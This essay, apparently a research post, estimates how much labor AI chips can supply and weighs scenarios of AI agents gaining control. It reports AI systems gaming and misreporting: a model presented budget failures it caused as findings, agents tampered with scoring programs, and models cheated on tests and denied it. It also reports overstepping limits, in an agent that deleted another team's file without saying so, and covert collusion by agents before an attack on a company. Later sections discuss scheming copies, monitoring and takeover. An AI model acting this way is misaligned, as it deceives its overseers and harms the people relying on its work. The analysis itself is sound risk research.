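That last assumption is certainly false. Companies also need chips to train new models and run experiments, which took more than half of OpenAI's compute in Epoch's 2025 estimate. Many chips belong to others. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* explains that other users run smaller language models, video generators, biology models and the recommender systems that choose what people see online. Some of the chips shipped by the end of 2027 will not yet be installed in a data center.

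When Li and Bye estimated possible revenues, they conservatively assumed that paying customers would use only 20% of the compute. A fifth of the range for the best models is 28 to 140 million full-time workers, and even the high end is only slightly above the number of US knowledge workers. This excludes the agents that AI companies run for themselves, which may be an increasingly large omission. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* measures use by OpenAI's own researchers, valued at API prices. That growth can't last long, because it would multiply use about 4,000-fold in a year.

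Forecasts that allow for better software are far higher. In AI 2027, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in April 2025, a leading company runs about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human speed by the end of 2027. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* estimates that this would take only 6% of the company's compute. Running nonstop at that speed, the copies would match the hours of about 210 million full-time workers, more than Li's low estimate for all the chips in the world. Li uses the models of 2026 and doesn't count any speed advantage, while the scenario assumes large efficiency gains that nobody had yet made.

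### How long parity would take

For Grace's argument, the rate of growth matters at least as much as the count. That rate depends on what one measures. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the capacity to run agents rose 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while raw computing power rose only 2.6-fold.

Memory explains much of the difference. An agent's context, the text it has to take into account, is long because it can include a large body of code and a record of what the agent has done so far. For each new token, the chip has to fetch stored results for that whole context as well as the model's parameters, so it spends even more of its time waiting for memory. According to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX*, the H200, an older Nvidia chip, does well with a few users at a time, but with many users it runs out of fast memory and has to keep the stored results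 in ordinary memory, which causes long delays. Newer chips have improved more in memory, and in the connections between chips, than their arithmetic speed suggests, so Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, built an index that includes all three.

*AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that long agent sessions now make up most of the traffic on deployed models.

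Li expects the 4.6-fold pace to slow, with good reason. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's memory bandwidth is growing 4.1-fold a year and its computing power 3.4-fold. As memory catches up, computing power will again become the limit, and capacity won't be able to grow faster than computing power does. Growth in chip sales has also slowed. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. It grew about sixfold in 2023, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, who see some signs of a further slowdown but none that are statistically significant. The installed total has grown faster than sales, at about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 in Epoch AI's *AI chip production* data, but if sales keep growing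 2.5-fold a year, growth in the total will eventually slow to the same rate.

Suppose that AI labor starts at 1% of human labor, about where Milkweed put its potential in 2025. It has to grow a hundredfold to reach parity. If it multiplies by g each year, this takes

years to parity = ln(100) ÷ ln(g).

| Growth per year | Where the rate comes from | Years from 1% to parity |
|---|---|---|
| 1.14-fold | 2% to parity in thirty years, as in the earlier illustration of Grace's scenario | 35 |
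| 2.5-fold | Computing power of chips sold per quarter | 5 |
| 3.4-fold | Epoch's May 2026 estimate for total computing power | 3.8 |
| 4.6-fold | Capacity to run agents, year to mid-2026 | 3 |

Grace imagined AI labor overtaking human labor after "several decades". If the hardware trends continue, it would take three to five years, and the slowdown that Li expects does not change this much. For it to take several decades, growth would have to fall to about 14% a year, which is closer to the growth of an ordinary successful industry than to the recent growth of AI chips.

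The table assumes the model stays the same, but better software could shorten these times. Stewart reports a finding by Epoch's David Roodman and Luke Emberson that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a constant budget would buy a hundred times as much labor in under two years. (Multiplying this by the hardware growth would partly double-count, because cheaper computing is one reason for the falling cost.) Milkweed assumed a tenfold yearly fall and so expected enough compute for 10% of knowledge work in 2026 and all of it in 2027. In practice, buyers tend to move to better and more expensive models, which uses up part of the gain. Li estimates that the best models, running on chips shipped through 2027, could supply the labor of 14 to 70% of a billion knowledge workers, so Milkweed's 2027 date looks somewhat early for the best models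 and late for cheap ones.

None of this rules out Grace's scenario, since she was writing about the labor AI systems actually supply, and the growth rates here are for what the hardware could support. AI labor might still take decades to catch up if models stayed unable to do most jobs, if organizations were very slow to use them, or if a war or a treaty cut off the supply of chips. But someone who expects it to take decades now has to give a reason of this kind, whereas in 2022 they could think there might not be enough computers.

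### Supply and demand for tokens

Capacity turns into labor only if somebody wants to use it. In May 2026, the evidence suggested that demand was growing much faster than supply. Epoch AI calculated how many tokens Nvidia's two newest types of chip, about 40% of the world's AI computing power, could produce with an open model called Kimi K2.6. The answer depended heavily on how much the model has to read before it writes:

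| Tokens read for every 1,000 written | Output tokens per second, worldwide |
|---|---|
| 8,000 (ordinary use) | 20 billion |
| 25,000 (typical coding agent) | 6 billion |
| 128,000 (long agent session) | 500 million |

The supply falls 40-fold from top to bottom on the same chips. Any count of AI workers that divides tokens by a fixed number per person, including Epoch's own 2025 count, therefore depends on how long the agents' sessions are.

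Epoch expected this supply to grow 3.4-fold a year. It had no direct measure of demand, but the number of tokens Google processes had been growing about tenfold a year, as had an outside estimate for all providers combined. Epoch also looked at programmers, the heaviest users. Apple reportedly allowed some of its engineers $300 of tokens a day, and Meta's 85,000 employees had used 60 trillion tokens in one month. If every programmer in the world who uses AI daily used tokens at similar rates, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second. For long agent sessions, that could be several times what the chips could produce. Anthropic was already cutting quotas at peak hours.

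Growth in tokens may overstate growth in work. *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* (Downing, 2026) reported that agents used 7.3 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, while humans used 1.4 trillion. But most of the agents' tokens came from rereading what they had already seen. An agent that takes fifty steps goes through most of the same material fifty times, so its token count is much larger than the amount of new material it reads. Epoch's 2025 estimate avoids most of this problem because it counts the tokens that models generate, but Google's totals very likely include what the models read.

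By October, Li and Bye were asking whether there would be enough work for the agents. If leading AI companies' revenues keep growing fivefold each year, they will reach about $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. Selling a fifth of the projected compute at current prices would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion, so customers would buy only a fifth to two fifths of the compute for sale, leaving a glut. But prices will probably fall, which would let the same money buy more agents, and the May estimate of tenfold growth in tokens is also evidence against a glut. It is hard to say whether there will be one.

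Whether chips are in shortage or glut makes some difference to the risk. In a shortage, nearly every chip is doing work that someone is paying for, so an AI system that wanted to run extra copies of itself would have to outbid a customer or take a machine whose loss people would soon notice. A glut is closer to the situation that worried Karnofsky, in which people are running fewer AI systems than their hardware could support.

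## How much of the count is usable labor, and whose goals it serves

Li estimates that the chips shipped from 2025 through 2027 could run the best models for as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees work. Some of those hours will produce nothing usable, and most of the rest may go to whatever people asked for. That makes the threat smaller than you would guess from the headcount. But a small part of this labor could matter a great deal if it all went into one important field.

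### Work that passes and work that doesn't

Epoch AI tested the quality of AI labor on its own staff's work. In October 2026, Stewart reports, it gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. It graded the results by the standard it applies to employees, where 100% means that Epoch could hand the task over. The two best models averaged 65%, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six met the employee standard, including the two that top Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

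A model that scores 65% does less than 65% of an employee's work, because somebody still has to find and fix the other 35%. In the October round, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do, which would have misled a reader who didn't check the setup.

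As long as people have to check AI output, the number of available checkers limits how much AI labor anyone can use, however many chips there are. This limit can disappear suddenly. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Usable labor could therefore grow in jumps, one task at a time, while the number of chips grows smoothly.

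Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, found only small effects on economy-wide productivity so far. Most firms were using AI lightly or not at all. Their analysis dates mostly from June 2026, and they expect large effects eventually.

But AI systems also do work that no human had managed. Carollo and colleagues cite the apparent resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, as an example of AI speeding up research. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics. Asking how many people that labor replaces makes little sense, because everyone who had tried had failed. Grace anticipated this in a 2022 footnote about math problems that nobody can solve.

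The same model can fail at an ordinary office task and succeed at something beyond every human expert. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls the model "almost" AGI for this reason, using a definition that covers only intellectual tasks done on a computer. No single conversion rate from tokens to workers can hold across such different tasks. A takeover attempt would probably need long, open-ended plans that nobody corrects, and agents are weak at those. It would also involve tasks with a clear test of success, such as breaking into a computer, and Hong and colleagues found that models do better on clearly defined tasks.

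### Counting tasks instead of workers

In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) ask what share of today's cognitive work AI will do. They divide the economy into tasks, such as reviewing a contract, and each task into instances, such as a particular contract review. AI takes over some instances and people keep others. They weight each task by what the economy originally spent on it, so they don't have to decide how many tokens equal a working day.

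The research sets out three scenarios for 2030 without assigning them probabilities. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work. For each scenario, Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) gives AI's share of all tasks in the economy, including physical ones. Comparing the two shares for the extreme scenario implies that cognitive tasks make up about two thirds of all tasks. The table uses this ratio to estimate the cognitive shares for the other scenarios.

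| Scenario for 2030 | Share of all tasks | Share of cognitive tasks | GDP compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 4% | about 6% | 1.6% higher |
| Substantial | 12% | about 18% | 8.3% higher |
| Extreme | nearly a third | almost half | 32% higher |

The 6% and 18% may overstate AI's own contribution, since they include tasks where AI only assists a person.

In the extreme scenario, AI and humans are nearly at parity on today's cognitive work within four years, about as fast as the hardware trends would allow. The modest scenario is much closer to the world Grace described, in which AI stays a small part of the total for a long time. Adoption accounts for much of the difference between scenarios. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, AI could do half of all knowledge work by 2030 in the substantial scenario, but people still do most of it without AI.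 Korinek and colleagues also asked 10,980 US adults what they expected, and the median answers were close to the substantial scenario.

The measure is incomplete for Grace's purposes because it counts only work that people already paid for. It leaves out new kinds of thinking that become worthwhile because AI is cheap, and it would also leave out any labor that AI systems put toward plans of their own. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that their framework omits catastrophic risks.

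### A few thousand people in the right field

Comparing AI labor with the whole workforce can understate the risk it poses. Most people's work has little effect on who controls the future, but work in a few small fields might have a large effect. AI research is the usual example, because it leads to more capable AI systems. Epoch estimated OpenAI's AI labor in 2025 as equivalent to 7 million workers. One in 700 of those, or about 10,000, would have equaled the combined staff of the leading AI companies, though this matters only if the AI workers could do the same jobs.

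AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* describes what this might look like at a leading company that spends 6% of its compute on running AI researchers. The fourth column below converts the number of copies into the equivalent number of people thinking at normal speed, using the forecast's figure of 10 words per second for human thought.

| 2027 | Copies | Tokens per second, each | Equivalent at human speed | Share of compute for experiments | Speedup of AI research |
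|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 300,000 | 230 | 5 million | 14% | 4 times |
| Second quarter | 400,000 | 290 | 9 million | 21% | 10 times |
| Third quarter | 500,000 | 360 | 14 million | 28% | 50 times |
| Fourth quarter | 600,000 | 430 | 19 million | 35% | 2,000 times |

(The forecast's summary has a higher figure for the end of the year, the million copies mentioned earlier.)

The quantity of labor rises less than fourfold over the year, while the speedup rises 500-fold. Almost all of the acceleration therefore comes from assuming that the AI workers become more capable, going from superhuman programmers in the first quarter to superintelligence in the fourth. The scenario requires a large AI workforce, but one made up of today's models would not be enough to produce it.

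The usual reply is that researchers also need to run experiments, which take compute and time. AI 2027 partly accepts this. Its forecast calls compute for experiments "an increasingly important bottleneck" and keeps the share of compute for running AI researchers at 6% because more of them would have too little compute for their experiments.

How much this limits progress depends on how well extra thinking can replace experiments. Korinek and colleagues assume that tasks across the economy are poor substitutes for each other, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. If the same held for research, with thinking and experiments equally important today, then

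progress = 1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ L + 0.5 ÷ E),

where L is research labor and E is experiments, both relative to today. A thousand times the labor with the same experiments gives just under twice the progress, and no amount of labor gives more than twice. AI 2027 has experiment compute growing about fivefold during 2027, which raises the ceiling to about 11 times. This is still a long way from 2,000.

The formula is only an illustration, and someone who expects a fast takeoff would reject its assumptions. Better researchers might learn more from each experiment, or find ways to run it on a tenth of the compute. In the economic model itself, faster innovation raises labor productivity by well under one percent by 2030, even in the extreme scenario. But Korinek and colleagues say this is probably a lower bound, because they leave out some of the feedback between research and automation. Korinek also coauthored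 a 2026 model with Davidson and others in which research accelerates explosively.

So far, AI systems seem to be much better at engineering than at research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes a test in which agents tried to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers. They had six days and thousands of dollars of compute, and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. Owen's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) concludes from early evidence that it can't yet.

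Agents do better when success is easy to measure. *Import AI 481* (Clark 2026) describes FrontierML, a set of 21 tasks in which an agent gets $10, $50 or $200 to build the best model it can. The stronger agents reliably built better models when they had more money. Latent Space reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that the model was finally the automated AI research intern he wanted. A million such interns could try out nearly every idea their supervisors had, as long as the experiments were cheap, but they would still depend on those supervisors for most of the good ideas.

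AI labor can also add to another small but important field, guarding against AI systems. AI 2027 forecasts that a leading company will spend 3 to 4% of its compute on monitoring in 2027, using a model with a tenth of the running cost to check half of what the other models read and write. In the earlier example, 100,000 scheming AI workers faced 10,000 human guards. With this kind of monitoring, they would also face a very large number of AI guards, provided the guards did not share the workers' aims.

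### What the tests of goals measure

Two sets of tests in 2026 measured how often AI systems do something other than what people wanted. The security startup Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores them. It uses 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the worst result, at 62.8%. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

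The UK's AI Security Institute found something similar on cybersecurity tasks. All five leading models it tested cheated, and most did not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026).

Neither Gray Swan's rates nor the Institute's result measures the share of AI labor directed at gaining power. An agent that tampers with its score acts to raise that score and may have no further goal. Multiplying 62.8% by a headcount would also be a mistake, because Gray Swan's scenarios give agents opportunities to cheat that most everyday work may not. The last rows in Grace's chain of shares still have to rest on judgment. The cheating rates do show that cheating depends heavily on the model, since the worst rate is nearly 80 times the best.

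### Millions of copies, a few minds

Grace's chain multiplies average shares, and averages work well for a human population because people differ. If one person in 200 is dishonest, an employer with 20,000 staff can expect about 100 dishonest employees, and is very unlikely to have none or 20,000. Copies of one AI model share the same training and weights, so they will tend to have the same dispositions.

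In the invented example from the first section, 0.5% of 20 million AI workers sought control. Suppose instead that each model has a 0.5% chance of seeking control, that all copies of a model are alike, and that the models divide the work equally. The expected number of control-seeking workers is 100,000 in every row of this table, but the situations are very different.

| Who does the work | Chance that any seek control | Number seeking control if one model does |
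|---|---|---|
| 20 million unrelated models | practically certain | 1 per model, about 100,000 in all |
| 10 unrelated models | 4.9% | 2 million |
| 1 model | 0.5% | 20 million |

With one model, almost certainly none of the copies are schemers, and otherwise all of them are. A society that prepared for 100,000 schemers would therefore have prepared for an outcome that never happens. The ten models in the middle row would probably also be less independent than the table assumes, because companies train their models on much of the same text with similar methods.

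Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group behind AI 2027, thinks about ten minds will decide almost everything. In an interview with Rodriguez recorded in September 2025, he imagined one to five companies, each running a million copies of one to three of its smartest AIs, and counted these as "basically 10 minds." He said nobody gets to choose what those minds value, because nobody knows how to give an AI system the values its developers intend.

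The measured behavior of today's models is less uniform than this. If every copy always did the same thing, Gray Swan would find cheating rates of either 0% or 100% on each scenario. Its averages don't show how uniform the copies are, but a model's behavior does depend on its instructions, the situation and partly on chance. Copies with the same values also won't necessarily cooperate, though Karnofsky assumed in 2022 that they would. But cooperation is possible, and *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI agents communicated and collaborated covertly before their July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

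Shared dispositions also help the defenders. Catching one copy of a model in a plot is strong evidence about all the copies, whereas catching one human spy reveals little about the other employees. The developer can then withdraw the whole model. With millions of copies at work, even rare slips should happen often enough to give monitors a chance to catch one. This is reassuring only if the monitors notice the slip and the copies don't all wait for the same good opportunity.

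### Grace's view in 2026

In 2022, Grace sketched a scenario in which AI labor took several decades to overtake human labor. By April 2026, in *AI: cognitive labor glut + new guys*, she expected "very much more cognitive labor" soon, and compared the change to the move from gathering wild plants to farming. She wrote that a vast amount of new cognitive labor, on its own, "seems actively great", because people use thinking for everything and have always been short of it.

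She worries more about who controls it. Every person is born with one brain's worth of thinking. Most people sell much of it but keep some to look after their own interests, for example by learning about politics or negotiating. A chief executive may indirectly control a million times as much thinking as one person, and AI could widen that gap considerably. AI 2027 forecasts that each of the two or three largest AI companies will have 15 to 20% of the world's AI compute by the end of 2027. The same share of Li's count would be equivalent to roughly 20 to 140 million full-time workers under one management. The AI systems doing this work would keep none of their thinking for their own interests, unless they did so covertly.

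The "new guys" in her title are AI agents that have goals and act on them, unlike tools, which do nothing until a person uses them. Until now, people could make new agents of any importance only by having children, so the number of agents could not change very fast, and new ones were a lot like everyone else. AI agents will be quick to make and worth a lot of money, so she expects an enormous number of them. Nobody knows what they would do with the world if humans could not stop them.

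Grace thinks each of these changes alone would probably not be an extinction risk. She sees danger in their happening together, with most of the new labor controlled by new agents whose values don't lead to a good future for humans. In the essay, she says little about how the agents would gain that control. Companies own the chips and direct the agents today, and in 2022 Grace expected the proceeds of AI labor to go mostly to the systems' owners. Either people would have to hand over control, perhaps because supervising so many agents was too expensive, or the agents would have to take it.
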